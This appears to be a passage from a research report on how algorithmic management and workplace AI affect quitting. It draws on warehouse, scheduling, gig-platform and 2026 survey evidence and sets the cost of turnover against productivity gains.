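Amazon's employment policies also encouraged people to leave. Fortune describes a model designed for turnover, which the company used to keep its workforce motivated and flexible. *Inside an Amazon warehouse*, a summary of the Times investigation, mentions that hourly workers stopped getting automatic raises after three years, had little chance of promotion and could receive a bonus for quitting. A competitor that used the same scanners but offered good chances of promotion might keep many more people. Amazon's starting wage of at least $15 an hour may also have attracted people who wanted money quickly and didn't plan to stay.

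Physical strain is harder to separate from the software. Warehouse work is tiring under any manager, but a worker who has 9 seconds per item will tire sooner than one who has 18. Dismissals are also hard to separate, since some happen because the system recorded a low rate. Adjusting for strain and dismissals would therefore remove part of the software's effect, but without the adjustment, an analysis would attribute to the software some injuries and dismissals that would have happened anyway.

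Comparing Amazon with other warehouses gives only limited evidence of how algorithmic management affects turnover. Most large American employers now use some algorithmic management, so the comparison is usually between two kinds of software. The gap in turnover also depends on the comparison group. Turnover in Amazon's own figures is about 2.7 times that in American transport and warehousing, but turnover in Californian counties with Amazon sites was only about 1.2 times the state's warehouse average. The county figures also include other employers, which probably made the gap look smaller.

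The Economic Policy Institute reports that turnover among warehouse workers in the Californian counties rose from 38.1% in 2011, the year before Amazon opened its first centre in the state, to 100.9% in 2017. But workers across the United States were more willing to quit in 2017 than just after the recession. Amazon also brought its pay policies, seasonal jobs and thousands of new hires at the same time as its scanners.

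A better test would be a staggered rollout of a tracking system across similar warehouses that kept their pay and hiring the same. In the French ruling, the regulator objected to particular indicators rather than to the whole job, so researchers could also test one indicator at a time. If a warehouse switched off its idle-time indicator and changed nothing else, a fall in quitting among workers with the same tenure would be good evidence that the indicator had been causing workers to quit.

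### Unstable hours and quitting

Researchers know more about why schedules lead people to leave. In *Uncertain Time*, Choper, Schneider and Harknett (2019) used Facebook advertisements to recruit hourly workers at large American shops and restaurant chains. They surveyed the workers in spring 2017 and contacted them again about seven months later. Of the original 5,174 workers, 47% answered the second survey, and 1,725 gave enough information for the main analysis.

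By then, 30.3% had left their jobs, and nearly nine in ten of them said they had quit. After adjustment for pay, tenure, hours and other factors, the departure rate was 37% for workers who usually learned their shifts three days or less in advance and 24% for those with at least two weeks' notice, or about 6.4% and 3.8% a month. Among people whose employer had cancelled a shift in the past month, 41% left, compared with 27% of the others. Among those who worked on call, keeping time free for a shift that might not happen, 34% left, compared with 27% of the others.

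Managers may give the worst shifts to workers they value least or expect to leave, so the schedules may not have caused the whole difference. Some of the quits may also have effectively been dismissals, since employers in these industries sometimes cut a worker's hours to zero and wait for her to resign.

Workers' own explanations do suggest that schedules affect turnover, though. About 26% of leavers cited a bad schedule, and they could choose more than one reason. Among workers with the least stable schedules, work-family conflict and lower job satisfaction seemed to explain much of the link between schedules and turnover. Financial strain didn't clearly explain it.

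In the version published in 2022, Choper and colleagues studied 1,827 workers and found that instability predicted departures for the third of them with relatively unstable schedules. An employer might therefore gain more by fixing its worst schedules than by making everyone's slightly more regular.

In *I Quit*, Bergman, David and Song (2023) tried to separate cause from correlation by studying nurses who visited patients at home for a large American agency. According to their 2021 working paper, the 1,182 full-time nurses learned each day's schedule only the evening before. Over about three years, 479 quit and the agency dismissed about 60. The nurses were salaried, so a change in their hours normally didn't change their pay.

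Bergman and colleagues measured how much each nurse's workload had varied over the previous 28 days:

volatility = standard deviation of daily visits / average daily visits

A nurse about to quit might receive fewer patients, which would make her schedule look volatile even if volatility hadn't caused her decision. Bergman and colleagues therefore used her colleagues' days off as an instrumental variable. When one nurse took a day off, the others at her branch had to cover her patients, and each made about 4% more visits that day. The researchers used these days off to predict each nurse's schedule volatility, then tested whether nurses with higher predicted volatility were more likely to quit.

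An increase of one standard deviation in volatility more than tripled a nurse's chance of quitting on a given day. Thirty days of high volatility raised the chance of quitting over a year by 20%. This appears to be a relative increase, since tripling the risk for one month adds two months' worth of risk to the usual twelve, or about 17%. If so, a nurse's 30% chance of quitting that year would rise to 36%.

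The effect is very large for a modest change in the working day. The average nurse made 4.3 visits a day, with a standard deviation of about 1.5. A one-standard-deviation increase in volatility would raise that 1.5 to about 1.9. Extra work may account for some of the effect, because a colleague's day off gives a nurse more patients as well as a less predictable schedule, usually for no extra pay. So the study is good evidence that covering for absent colleagues makes nurses quit, but weaker evidence that unpredictability alone does.

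People will also give up pay for control over their hours. The working paper cites an experiment in which applicants to an American call centre would have accepted 20% less pay, on average, to avoid a schedule set at the employer's discretion. Lewis's respondents would have given up slightly less, 16%, to avoid extreme surveillance.

### An experiment at Gap

*Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) reports on a randomised trial in 28 stores of the clothing retailer Gap in the San Francisco and Chicago areas, from November 2015 to August 2016. The researchers randomly chose 19 stores to introduce more regular shifts, an app for swapping shifts and a loose promise of at least 20 hours a week for some part-timers. Some of these stores also got extra staff at busy times.

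Total turnover didn't fall, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the other studies. All 28 stores had just adopted two weeks' notice and stopped using on-call shifts, so the trial couldn't test the effect of either change. The remaining changes made schedules only slightly more stable. In the third quarter of 2016, managers or staff changed the start or end time of 38% of shifts by at least 15 minutes in the chosen stores, compared with 43% in the others.

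Williams and colleagues report that fewer experienced workers left. Their preliminary evidence is that people who quit in the chosen stores had worked there, on average, 10.8 months less than would otherwise have been expected. However, this average could also fall because more beginners quit. If total departures really stayed the same, fewer experienced staff leaving must have meant more new staff leaving. Alternatively, total turnover may have fallen, but by too little for the researchers to detect with only 28 stores.

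Experienced staff had more reason to stay because their hours stabilized more than those of newer colleagues. Sales per hour worked rose by about 5%, and Williams and colleagues think that keeping experienced sales staff was a likely cause.

### Is the software to blame for unstable hours?

Gap already used scheduling software before the trial. Williams and colleagues explain that such programs typically forecast demand from a store's sales or customer numbers in the same week a year earlier, adjusted for recent trends and the weather. They convert the forecast into hours of work and assign these to full-time staff first. Part-timers share the rest, and because more of them are usually available than the store needs, each may get only a few hours.

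Software that schedules staff only to match customer numbers does nothing to keep a worker's shifts the same from week to week. At Gap, though, changes in customer numbers explained only 30% of the weekly variation in staff hours, and store managers blamed head office for much of the rest. One store prepared for a delivery of 250 boxes and received 11. Another had to add 100 to 150 hours of work at four days' notice because senior managers were coming to visit. Head office could have prevented these changes, but better forecasting software in the stores wouldn't have.

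Managers also edited the schedules, so the final version was partly theirs. When the researchers encouraged them to rely less on the program and repeat more shifts from week to week, one manager's scheduling time fell from three or four hours to an hour and a half. The program had been varying shifts in ways the manager then had to fix.

Other software gave workers more control. In the stores with the shift-swapping app, 62% of part-timers used it to offer or take a shift. Afterwards, 75% of staff in the chosen stores said they had a say in which days they worked, compared with 66% elsewhere, although the other changes may have contributed. In weeks when people used the app, they worked an average of one hour less than planned. This suited anyone who wanted time off, but about half the part-timers wanted more hours.

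The other two studies can't isolate the software's effect either. Branch managers set the home nurses' schedules, and *Uncertain Time* measured things like advance notice and cancelled shifts, not whether software had set the schedules. Together, the three studies suggest that unstable hours make people leave, but they don't show that workers mind such hours more when software sets them.

Software might reduce quitting if employers gave it a different goal. In their working paper, Bergman and colleagues simulated three rules: sharing each day's visits equally among the nurses on duty, spreading each nurse's visits evenly over her week, and passing unusually heavy loads to part-timers. They estimated that these rules would lower the daily chance of quitting by 5% to 16%. A scheduling program could apply any of them, although the third might make part-timers' hours less stable.

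An employer could test the two effects separately. It could measure the harm of instability by using the same scheduling program in two groups of stores and penalising late changes in only one. To measure any dislike of being scheduled by software, it could keep notice and hours the same in all stores and let managers write the final schedule in half of them.

### Leaving an app

Ride-hailing and delivery platforms also assign work by algorithm, but their workers have no job to resign from in the usual sense. A courier who dislikes a new pay formula can close the app and open it again a few days later. The platform's records look the same whether a courier who hasn't worked for a month has left for good, gone on holiday or switched to a rival app.

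Researchers have to choose how long a platform worker must be inactive before they count the worker as having left. A student who drives only in the summer would be counted as leaving every autumn under a 30-day rule, but never under a one-year rule. Platforms can also block a worker's account, which is closer to dismissal than to quitting.

Workers can also leave partially, by cutting their hours. Suppose 100 couriers each work 20 hours a week, and the platform changes its pay formula. Ten stop working, 40 halve their hours and the rest carry on as before. Only 10% have left, but total hours have fallen by 30%. In a conventional job, many of those 40 people would have had to choose between staying full time and quitting.

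Because drivers can easily return to an app, they also have less reason to hesitate before leaving. An employee who quits a warehouse job may not get her old shift or seniority back, so she may put up with a bad month. A driver gives up much less by taking a month off. A high exit rate on an app is therefore weaker evidence of unhappiness than the same rate in a warehouse.

A low exit rate doesn't show that workers like the algorithm. A driver may resent how the app assigns trips but stay because no other job lets her stop when her child's school closes. Bergman and colleagues cite a study of Uber in which the average driver would have needed 21% more pay to prefer fixed hours to flexible ones (38% for women and 19% for men).

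That freedom has limits. Platforms generally pay only for time spent on a task, so couriers have to work when customers are ordering. In a survey described in *Workers' Health under Algorithmic Management*, about two-thirds of ride-hailing and delivery workers felt stressed about taking longer breaks at peak times. Some platforms also allow or require workers to book shifts in advance, which makes the work more like an ordinary job but doesn't guarantee an ordinary wage.

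A platform could test whether a new pay or dispatch algorithm drives people away by staggering its introduction across cities and comparing workers with the same tenure. It would need to track hours as well as exits, count blocked accounts separately and wait long enough to see who came back. Data from rival apps would also help, since a driver who moves all her trips to a competitor has left the platform but is still managed by an algorithm.

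## What workers and managers say in surveys, and how far it predicts quitting

In one recent survey, 58% of young frontline workers at firms using AI said they planned to quit because AI had made their jobs worse. Yet the official US monthly quit rate stayed between 1.9% and 2.1% from May to October 2026. Such survey answers are better evidence of what workers dislike than of how many will quit.

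### The surveys behind the headlines

The 58% comes from a December 2026 study by the research firm Workplace Intelligence and UKG, which sells software for managing staff, pay and schedules. They surveyed about 7,400 frontline workers in ten countries and 1,770 executives in the United States, Britain and Australia, according to *Executives say AI is helping frontline workers. The workers disagree* (Dunham, 2026). Frontline workers, such as shop staff, nurses and factory workers, often have to be physically present to do their jobs. The table combines Dunham's figures with those in *Gen Z workers ready to quit over AI* (Blake, 2026). Gen Z means people born from about 1997.

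| Workers' answer | Gen Z frontline workers | All frontline workers |
|---|---|---|
| My company uses AI the wrong way | 86% | 78% |
| AI has made my job harder | 73% | 65% |
| AI has increased my workload and burned me out | 63% | 49% |
| I plan to quit because AI has made my job worse | 58% | Not reported |

Among executives at companies using AI for frontline work, 91% thought it was making those jobs easier. But the executives came from three countries and the workers from ten, so the figures don't compare bosses with their own staff. It is also unclear whom some of the figures describe. Dunham, for example, applies the 49% to frontline workers overall, while Blake applies it only to those who use AI.

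A year earlier, UKG's *More Perspectives from the Frontline Workforce* (2025) gave more positive results. The survey company Walr questioned 8,200 frontline workers for it, and those who used AI were less likely to report burnout (Davison, *Frontline workers using AI less likely to burn out*, 2026). However, AI use ranged from 84% in India to 28% in the United States, according to Workplace Intelligence's *Frontline Worker AI Use Study*. In a sample with equal numbers from those two countries, three-quarters of the AI users would be Indian. Any difference between Indian and American jobs, or in how readily people admit to burnout, would then look like an effect of AI.

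Both messages suit UKG, which sells workforce software, because they give employers a reason to buy AI that relieves burnout and to replace badly designed AI that drives people out. That interest may influence which questions UKG asks and which answers it publicises, though it doesn't make either result wrong. The burnout rate UKG reported among frontline workers changed much less than the headlines did, from 76% in 2025 to 79% in 2026.

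ZipRecruiter, an online jobs marketplace, published another widely quoted survey in October 2026. *AI makes work more enjoyable* (Tilo, 2026) reports that 52.2% of respondents enjoyed work more because of AI, while 25.1% planned to leave because of how their employer "views or uses AI". These results don't conflict, because the two groups could be entirely different people.

Some of those planning to leave may want more AI. ZipRecruiter suggests that workers' concerns could include an employer not using AI at all. In their next job, 20.4% of respondents wanted more AI and 30.5% wanted less. Enjoyment also varied with rank. Among directors, vice-presidents and other senior leaders, 76.5% enjoyed work more with AI. In the same group, 83.5% had access to AI training, compared with 45.3% of entry-level workers.

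### How the wording affects the answer

The 58% figure combines three claims: that a worker plans to quit, that AI has made her job worse, and that this is why she is leaving. If the questionnaire put all three in one statement, someone who was leaving for better pay but also disliked the software could easily have agreed with it.

In UKG's 2025 survey, a third of frontline workers also said they would quit if their employer forced them to use AI illogically, according to TechIntelPro's *UKG AI cuts frontline burnout but job fears persist*. Few people want to use any tool illogically, so this is weak evidence about the AI they actually have. When UKG asked more generally why frontline workers would quit, the top reason was financial strain. The general question is a better guide to what matters most to them because it isn't framed around AI as the problem.

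None of these surveys shows how many people would have wanted to leave without AI. In early 2026, 31% of British workers told SHRM, an association of personnel managers, that they had actively looked for another job in the past year (*The Global Employee Monitor*). The question wasn't about leaving because of AI. *The job market is brutal* (Stoller, 2026) reports that nearly one in three workers want to quit. ZipRecruiter's 25.1% is therefore no higher than the share of people who might be looking anyway. ZipRecruiter (2026) also found that 82.5% of workers use AI at least a little, so many people will both plan to leave and have a complaint about AI, whether or not the two are connected.

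Survey questions about specific changes at work are more useful. Dunham cites a Gallup survey in which 29% of employees at organisations that had adopted AI said the technology had raised how much they were expected to finish in a day. In ZipRecruiter's *More Jobs, Higher Bar* (2026), 57% of employers said they expected more productivity because of AI. These answers support the idea that employers fill some of the time AI saves with more work, but they don't show that anyone quit as a result.

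### Delivery riders and three kinds of control

Academic surveys usually ask about the software and about leaving in separate questions, and some also distinguish between different kinds of control. KeAi's *Online platform algorithmic control and gig workers' turnover intention in China* (2026) summarises a study of 242 food-delivery riders who answered two questionnaires a month apart. It divided algorithmic control into three parts:

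- constraint, meaning limits on what riders may do;
- tracking, meaning the monitoring and evaluation of things like their location and speed;
- guidance, such as route information and instructions.

Riders who reported more constraint or tracking felt more relative deprivation, the sense that they got less than they deserved or less than others like them. Those who felt more deprived were more inclined to leave. Guidance weakened this effect and was also directly associated with a lower intention to leave. KeAi, the journal's publisher, gives the direction of each link but not its size, so it is unclear whether better guidance could offset heavy tracking.

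Guidance may help because a rider who knows where to go and what to do next has less to work out. *Perceived Algorithmic Control and Work Engagement in Platform Gig Work* makes this argument and treats guidance as a resource that could reduce stress and exhaustion. The result also fits the bakery experiment, in which untrained workers left more often after their employer removed checklists.

Studies that combine all kinds of control reach conflicting results. Yu, Liu and colleagues, in *Research on the Influence Mechanism of Algorithmic Control*, surveyed 226 riders and found that those who reported more control had a stronger intention to leave, partly because they felt less secure in their work. *The Impact of Perceived Algorithmic Control on Gig Workers' Turnover Intention*, also a survey of Chinese riders, found that those who reported more control had a weaker intention to leave. Its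 researchers warn that this result is a correlation, and that riders may have adapted to a system they can't change.

*"Double-edged Sword" Effect of Perceived Algorithmic Control on Turnover Intention*, a three-stage survey of 430 gig workers, found that perceived control was associated with more burnout, which raised the intention to leave, but also with more engagement in the work, which lowered it. Among people who worked mainly to earn a living, control was less strongly linked to burnout and more strongly linked to engagement. The overall result may therefore depend on which workers a study recruits and on whether its questions mostly concern route guidance or penalties.

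In all these studies, the same person describes both the software and their intention to leave. A rider who has had a bad week may rate the tracking as oppressive and say he wants to quit, even if the tracking is not the reason. Waiting a month between questionnaires reduces the effect of a passing mood, but not of a gloomy temperament or a lasting problem such as low pay.

Riders who leave during the month between questionnaires may not answer the second one, which could make tracking look less harmful. Researchers could count those departures as an outcome, and would learn more from them than from another question about intentions.

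Employees report similar problems. In a survey of Swedish warehouse workers published by FEPS, a centre-left European think tank, those under more algorithmic control reported less autonomy, less trust and heavier workloads. Any of these could lead someone to quit, but the survey captures only one point in time, so the correlation may also reflect employers using more software in warehouses that were already unpleasant.

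### What managers report

Managers in the OECD's six-country survey were less enthusiastic than UKG's executives. Nearly two-thirds of those using algorithmic management had at least one concern about it. The most common was that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision (28%), while 27% said they couldn't follow the software's logic and 27% thought it didn't adequately protect workers' physical and mental health. American managers, whose firms monitor and evaluate workers most heavily, were the most likely to have concerns.

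Much of the contrast may arise because the surveys asked different questions. UKG reported whether executives thought AI made jobs easier, while the OECD asked managers about particular problems. A manager could truthfully say both that software makes a warehouse job easier and that nobody knows whom to blame when it makes a mistake.

The software may also suit managers better than the people they manage. In the OECD survey, 60% of managers said it improved their decisions, and *Algorithmic management in the workplace* reports that managers often thought it improved their own job satisfaction. If it made managers more likely to stay but some of their staff more likely to quit, a firm's overall turnover rate could hide the difference.

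Staff resistance affects which firms adopt the software. Among firms without algorithmic management in the four European countries and Japan, resistance was the second most common reason for not adopting it, after cost. Workers at firms that adopt it may therefore mind it less than workers elsewhere would, which would make their quit rate a poor guide to quitting at other firms.

### Does it help if workers have a say?

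Nearly two-thirds of firms in the OECD survey said they consulted workers or their representatives about the software. But these consultations mainly involve managers, according to TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*. TUAC represents trade unions at the OECD, so it has an interest in the matter. Its criticism fits UKG's finding that 59% of frontline workers had never been asked how AI was affecting them. TUAC also points to Nordic evidence that algorithmic management does less harm where workers have substantial influence over company decisions.

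Worker representation doesn't seem to stop employers from monitoring staff. Belloc and colleagues analysed a 2019 survey of more than 21,000 European workplaces, about 27% of which used data analytics to monitor employees' performance. Workplaces with a union, works council or similar body were 3.6 percentage points more likely to do so than comparable workplaces without one. The difference remained after they adjusted for strikes and poor relations at work, so employers' efforts to control hostile staff probably don't fully explain it.

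To get closer to cause and effect, Belloc and colleagues used laws that give workers a right to representation once a workplace reaches a certain size. They compared workplaces within four employees of that threshold. Those above it were 4.6 percentage points more likely to have a representative body and also 4.6 points more likely to use digital monitoring.

The two gaps are suspiciously equal in size. If the threshold affected monitoring only by creating more representative bodies, every extra body would have had to lead its employer to start monitoring. Chance, or other rules that apply at the same threshold, probably explains some of the gap in monitoring. That gap was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared only workplaces even closer to the threshold.

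Belloc and colleagues' model assumes that representatives make workers less resentful of monitoring. If so, they could also reduce quitting, but the study didn't measure departures. The Chinese trial in which workers rated their managers is better evidence that giving workers a say can keep them in their jobs, although they were rating people rather than software.

### How often do people act on their plans?

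Researchers have often compared what workers say about leaving with what they later do. *A Meta-Analysis of Antecedents and Correlates of Employee Turnover* (Griffeth, Hom and Gaertner, 2000) combined many such studies and found a correlation of about 0.38, where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one. An earlier review by Steel and Ovalle (1984) found a correlation of 0.50.

The table shows what a correlation of 0.38 could look like among 200 workers. In this invented example, a quarter plan to leave and 22.5% quit within a year, the yearly equivalent of the current American quit rate.

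| | Quit within a year | Stay |
|---|---|---|
| Plan to leave | 25 | 25 |
| Don't plan to leave | 20 | 130 |

People who say they plan to leave are almost four times as likely to quit as the rest (50% compared with 13%), so their answers are worth taking seriously. But half of them stay, and 20 of the 45 people who quit had not said they planned to.

Each extra person who plans to leave adds, on average, less than one resignation. If an AI tool led ten more of these workers to plan to leave, and they behaved like the others with such plans, about four more people would quit, because some of the ten would stay and one or two would have quit anyway. This estimate may be too high if the survey question encouraged people to blame AI. The studies behind the correlation mostly asked about leaving in general, and answers to "are you leaving because of AI?" may predict departures less well.

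### Stated plans and the quit rate in 2026

Neither the ZipRecruiter survey nor the Gen Z survey is a plausible forecast of quitting over the next twelve months. If everyone who told ZipRecruiter they were leaving over AI did so within a year, those departures alone would exceed the 22.5% of workers who quit for any reason in a year at the current rate. For 58% of Gen Z workers to leave within a year, about 7% of those still in their jobs would have to quit each month, twice the rate in American hotels and restaurants, which have some of the highest turnover. Young people do change jobs more often than older ones, though, and "plan to quit" doesn't have to mean this year.

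The table shows monthly quit rates in industries with many frontline workers, and in finance and insurance for comparison. The rates come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Quits levels and rates by industry and region*, and those for August 2026 are preliminary. The last column converts the monthly rates to the chance of quitting within a year.

| Industry | August 2025 | August 2026 | Yearly equivalent, 2026 |
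|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels and restaurants | 3.9% | 3.5% | 35% |
| Retail | 2.4% | 3.0% | 31% |
| Health care and social assistance | 2.2% | 2.0% | 22% |
| Transport, warehousing and utilities | 2.0% | 1.9% | 21% |
| Finance and insurance | 1.2% | 1.0% | 11% |
| All industries | 2.0% | 1.9% | 21% |

Quitting rose in retail, fell in hotels and restaurants, and hardly changed in warehousing and transport, so frontline workers were not leaving in unusual numbers across the board. AI may still have affected quitting at particular firms without showing up in these figures. If it added half a percentage point to the monthly quit rate at workplaces employing a tenth of all workers, the national rate would rise by only 0.05 points, too little to see in figures rounded to one decimal place.

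Plans to look for work have risen much faster than quits. Recruiting Headlines' *The AI Ripple Effect* reports that 46% of American professionals planned to look for a new job in the second half of 2026, up from 27% a year earlier, a relative increase of 70%. The figures come from Robert Half, a recruitment firm. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Summary* (2026) shows that 3.4 million Americans quit in September 2026, about 12% more than a year before. At that rate, about 12% of workers would quit in six months. Robert Half's professionals are only part of the workforce, but the gap between 46% and 12% suggests that many searches don't lead to a move.

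### Why unhappy workers stay

A weak market for new jobs can keep people in work they dislike, even when few employers are cutting staff. In October 2026, American employers hired at a rate of 3.4% a month, and layoffs were close to a record low. A call-centre agent who hated her new scoring software was therefore unlikely to lose her job, but might have struggled to find another. Irwin describes the quit rate as a useful sign of how confident workers are that they can find something else. (The hiring rate isn't fully independent evidence, because someone who changes jobs counts as both a quit and a hire.)

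Surveys suggest that many people feel trapped. More than a third of British workers feel stuck in their job, according to research by the personnel-software company Workday (Kelly, 2026, *More than a third of UK workers feel "stuck" in their job*). In a ZipRecruiter survey of Americans who had recently started a job, most said they would leave for higher pay, but opportunities to do so seemed scarce (Munis, 2026, *Desperate job seekers are abandoning the idea of a 'dream job'*).

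In the logit model, poor outside options can hide the harm a tool does. Suppose a worker's monthly quit hazard is 2.0%, and new software lowers the value of her job by 0.5, which raises the hazard to 3.2%. If her outside option were better by 1, the hazard would be 5.2% without the software and 8.3% with it. She dislikes the software equally in both cases, but it adds about 1.2 percentage points to her monthly chance of quitting in the weak job market and 3.1 in the strong one. An employer that tested the software in 2026 could therefore underestimate how many people would leave once hiring picked up.

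Some companies already predict a wave of departures. ZipRecruiter expects workers who are unhappy about AI to move when the market improves. Work Institute's *2026 Retention Report* (2026), based mainly on interviews with people who have left their jobs, similarly argues that employees are putting off leaving. Work Institute advises employers on retention, so it benefits if employers worry about departures.

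Work Institute's own data show only a small direct effect of AI on turnover so far. Job security more than doubled as a reason for leaving in 2025, which Work Institute attributes partly to anxiety about AI, but it accounted for no more than about 1.4% of departures, compared with nearly a fifth for career-related reasons. Some AI-related departures may be counted in other categories, since a worker who leaves because software has sped up her job might give her workload or her manager as the reason.

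A wave of resignations won't necessarily follow when more jobs become available, either. By then, some workers will have gotten used to the software, and their employers may have improved or dropped it. In October 2026, job openings reached 4.6% of all posts, the highest rate since May 2024, yet the quit rate edged down. Openings in finance and insurance alone rose by 162,000. Only about 1% of workers in that industry quit each month, so it would be a good place to look for delayed departures if those openings turn into hires.

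## What a change in quitting is worth against a productivity gain

An employer may rationally keep a tool that leads workers to quit if the extra output is worth more than the cost of replacing them. Estimates of that cost vary widely, partly because much of it is indirect.

### What a departure costs

When someone leaves, the firm has to advertise the job, interview applicants and train a replacement. It loses output while the post is empty and while the replacement learns. Colleagues also lose time covering the missing shifts and showing the replacement what to do.

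In *How Costly Is Turnover?*, Kuhn and Yu (2021) estimated most of these costs from daily sales at 118 shops run by one Chinese menswear company. Each shop had two to seven sales staff, and 186 people left in 2015 and 2016. All of them resigned, because the company didn't dismiss sales staff unless it closed a shop.

Comparing shops with high and low turnover would have been misleading, because staff earned commission on their shop's sales and poor sales could have made them leave. The company required two weeks' notice, so any unusual fall in sales during those two weeks came after the worker's decision to leave and was probably a result of it. Kuhn and Yu compared sales around each departure with sales on days more than 30 days from any departure or hire, after adjusting for the shop and the date.

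Each departure cost about $1,654 in sales. The shop lost about $450 around the time the worker gave notice, when colleagues were helping to find a replacement, and about the same in her last four days, when she and her colleagues seem to have made less effort. The newcomer's first days cost $354, and running the shop a person short cost an average of $400 per departure. In two-person shops, where the staff never worked at the same time, neither of the first two losses appeared.

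After subtracting the cost of the unsold clothes and adding managers' time and some overlapping wages, Kuhn and Yu put the total at $1,132. That was 63 days' pay, or about 17% of a year's. A 10% rise in turnover would cost the company about as much as a 0.6% pay rise. The figure is so low partly because the notice period gave the company time to hire, so only a quarter of departures left a shop short-staffed. A warehouse whose workers leave without notice doesn't have that time.

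Other estimates are much higher. Equitable Growth's *Improving U.S. labor standards and the quality of jobs*, a research review that argues for better labour standards, puts the average cost of a departure at 40% of a year's salary. For contact centres, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates of $10,000 to $20,000 per departing agent. Those figures can't apply everywhere, because the Philippine call-centre jobs in the AI interview experiment paid at most $435 a month, and $10,000 would be nearly two years' pay.

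Turnover can also help, for example when a better worker replaces a weak one. *Performance Costs and Benefits of Collective Turnover* (Zubanov and Shakina, 2023) found some benefits at one of two retail firms, but the losses were larger at both. At the menswear company, replacing people was so cheap that Kuhn and Yu calculated it would pay to replace a typical mid-career worker who was more than 2.3% less productive than average with an average one. They warned against dismissing people on that basis, since the company would also have to pay severance and morale would suffer.

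### How many extra departures a gain can pay for

Suppose a tool raises output by a proportion g, a worker's yearly output is worth v, and each departure costs C. The tool then brings in g × v per job each year. If it also causes d extra departures per job each year, those cost d × C. The firm still comes out ahead as long as

d < g × v / C

Both examples in the table assume output worth $40,000 a year and a cost of $10,000 per departure, the lower of the contact-centre estimates. The last column shows the results if each departure costs $20,000.

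| Illustration | Value of gain per job | Extra departures it can pay for | If each departure costs $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gain: 15% | $6,000 a year | 0.60 a year | 0.30 a year |
| Small gain: 2% | $800 a year | 0.08 a year | 0.04 a year |

An extra 0.60 departures per post each year means 60 more departures a year at a site with 100 posts. If the firm refills each post at once, this adds five percentage points to the monthly departure rate. The monthly rates can be added up over the year because the rule counts everyone who leaves a post, including replacements. The small productivity gain would cover the cost of an increase of only about 0.7 points in the monthly rate. At the car maker, the improvement in work from extra monitoring was worth less than the cost of replacing the people who left.

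If an assistant cuts a call centre's annual agent turnover from 60% to 40%, the firm saves $2,000 per job. That is a third of what it earns from a 15% rise in output, so a manager could reasonably buy the assistant for its productivity gain and treat better retention as a bonus.

The price of the tool has to be subtracted from the gain. If it costs $600 per worker a year, the large gain can still offset 0.54 extra departures, but the small one can offset only 0.02. The value of output should also exclude materials and other costs that rise with it. The firm also needs a use for the extra output. A support centre that receives no more customer questions benefits only if it cuts hours or uses the freed time for other useful work.

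The output lost when beginners replace workers who quit is also easy to count twice. An estimate that follows the same workers before and after they get a tool leaves out this loss, so C has to include it. A comparison of the whole site's output before and after adoption already includes the loss, so C should exclude it.

Finally, the rule assumes that a replacement will eventually be as good as the person who left. If an agent produces $8,000 a year more than her replacement and would have stayed two more years, her departure costs $16,000 on top of the usual $10,000. A tool that mainly drives out strong performers could therefore lose money even if it adds few departures.

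### Expressing quits as a change in pay

A change in quitting is easier to judge when compared with a pay rise. In *The Payoffs of Higher Pay*, Emanuel and Harrington (2026) studied a large American company that introduced its own minimum base wage of $15 an hour in its warehouses. About half already paid that much. The others raised base pay by $0.50 to $2, depending on how far below $15 they had been. The researchers compared how departures changed at warehouses with larger, smaller or no raises.

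A raise of $1 an hour, or 5.5% of average take-home pay, cut monthly departures from 8.4 workers per 100 to 4.3. The drop came from fewer quits, and firings didn't change. However, Emanuel and Harrington counted people fired for poor attendance as quits. Absences also fell, so part of the drop in quits may be a drop in those firings.

The 48% fall in departures after the 5.5% raise implies an elasticity of 8.7 (48 / 5.5), or about 8.7% fewer departures for each 1% of extra pay. At that rate, a tool that cuts departures by 10% does as much for retention as a raise of about 1.1% (10 / 8.7). Other estimates give very different answers.

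| Where the estimate comes from | Fall in departures from 1% more pay | Raise equivalent to 10% fewer departures |
|---|---|---|
| Company minimum wage, Emanuel and Harrington | 8.7% | 1.1% |
| Earlier $2 raise at one of the same firm's warehouses | 3.2% to 4.8% | 2.1% to 3.1% |
| Menswear shops, Kuhn and Yu | About 1% | About 10% |
| Median from American and British surveys, cited by Kuhn and Yu | 0.5% | 20% |

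Even the first row is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.7 to 15.7. The company introduced the raise during the pandemic, and its warehouses were near many others, so workers could easily compare pay and move. The raise reduced departures by less where there were fewer warehouse jobs nearby. The effect also grew over the following year, so an early measurement would have given a smaller elasticity.

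Another problem is that the conversion reflects only people close to leaving. Quitting can rise even when most people's jobs have improved, as in the earlier example of an algorithmic boss that a tenth of workers hated. The equivalent raise or pay cut therefore isn't necessarily what the tool is worth to the average worker.

At the warehouse company, lower turnover recovered only $0.36 of each extra dollar spent on pay, based on the finance team's estimate that each new hire cost $1,950, including training, drug tests and badges. But workers also moved 5.7% more boxes an hour, which was worth about $1.33 an hour at the company's existing labour cost per box. The raise cost $1.30 an hour, including taxes and benefits.

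The gain in output is less certain than the fall in departures. When Emanuel and Harrington randomly reassigned the raises among warehouses on paper, 12% of the reshuffles produced an output gain at least as large as the one observed, and 4% produced at least as large a fall in departures. Still, the finance team had left output out of its calculation. A firm that uses such a narrow figure for C will overestimate how many extra departures a productivity gain can offset. With C at $1,950 and output at $40,000, a gain of just 5% would seem to justify an extra departure per job every year.

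### When AI makes workers cheaper to replace

So far C has been fixed, but AI can lower it. If an AI assistant lets agents with two months' experience perform as well as unassisted agents with more than six months' experience, the firm loses less output each time it replaces someone.

Suppose $6,000 of the $10,000 cost of a departure is output lost during a newcomer's first six months. If AI shortens that period to two months and the loss shrinks in proportion, the lost output falls to $2,000 and the total cost of a departure falls to $6,000. A 15% productivity gain would then offset one extra departure per job each year instead of 0.60.

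The firm also has less reason to spend money on keeping people. With turnover of 60%, a better shift pattern that cut departures by a tenth would have saved $600 per job before the firm adopted the assistant, but would save only $360 afterwards. If the new shifts cost $500 per job, they would no longer be worth introducing. An assistant could therefore make each call less stressful and still lead to a worse job, because the employer stops paying for other things that made people stay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't check whether the software company responded in this way.

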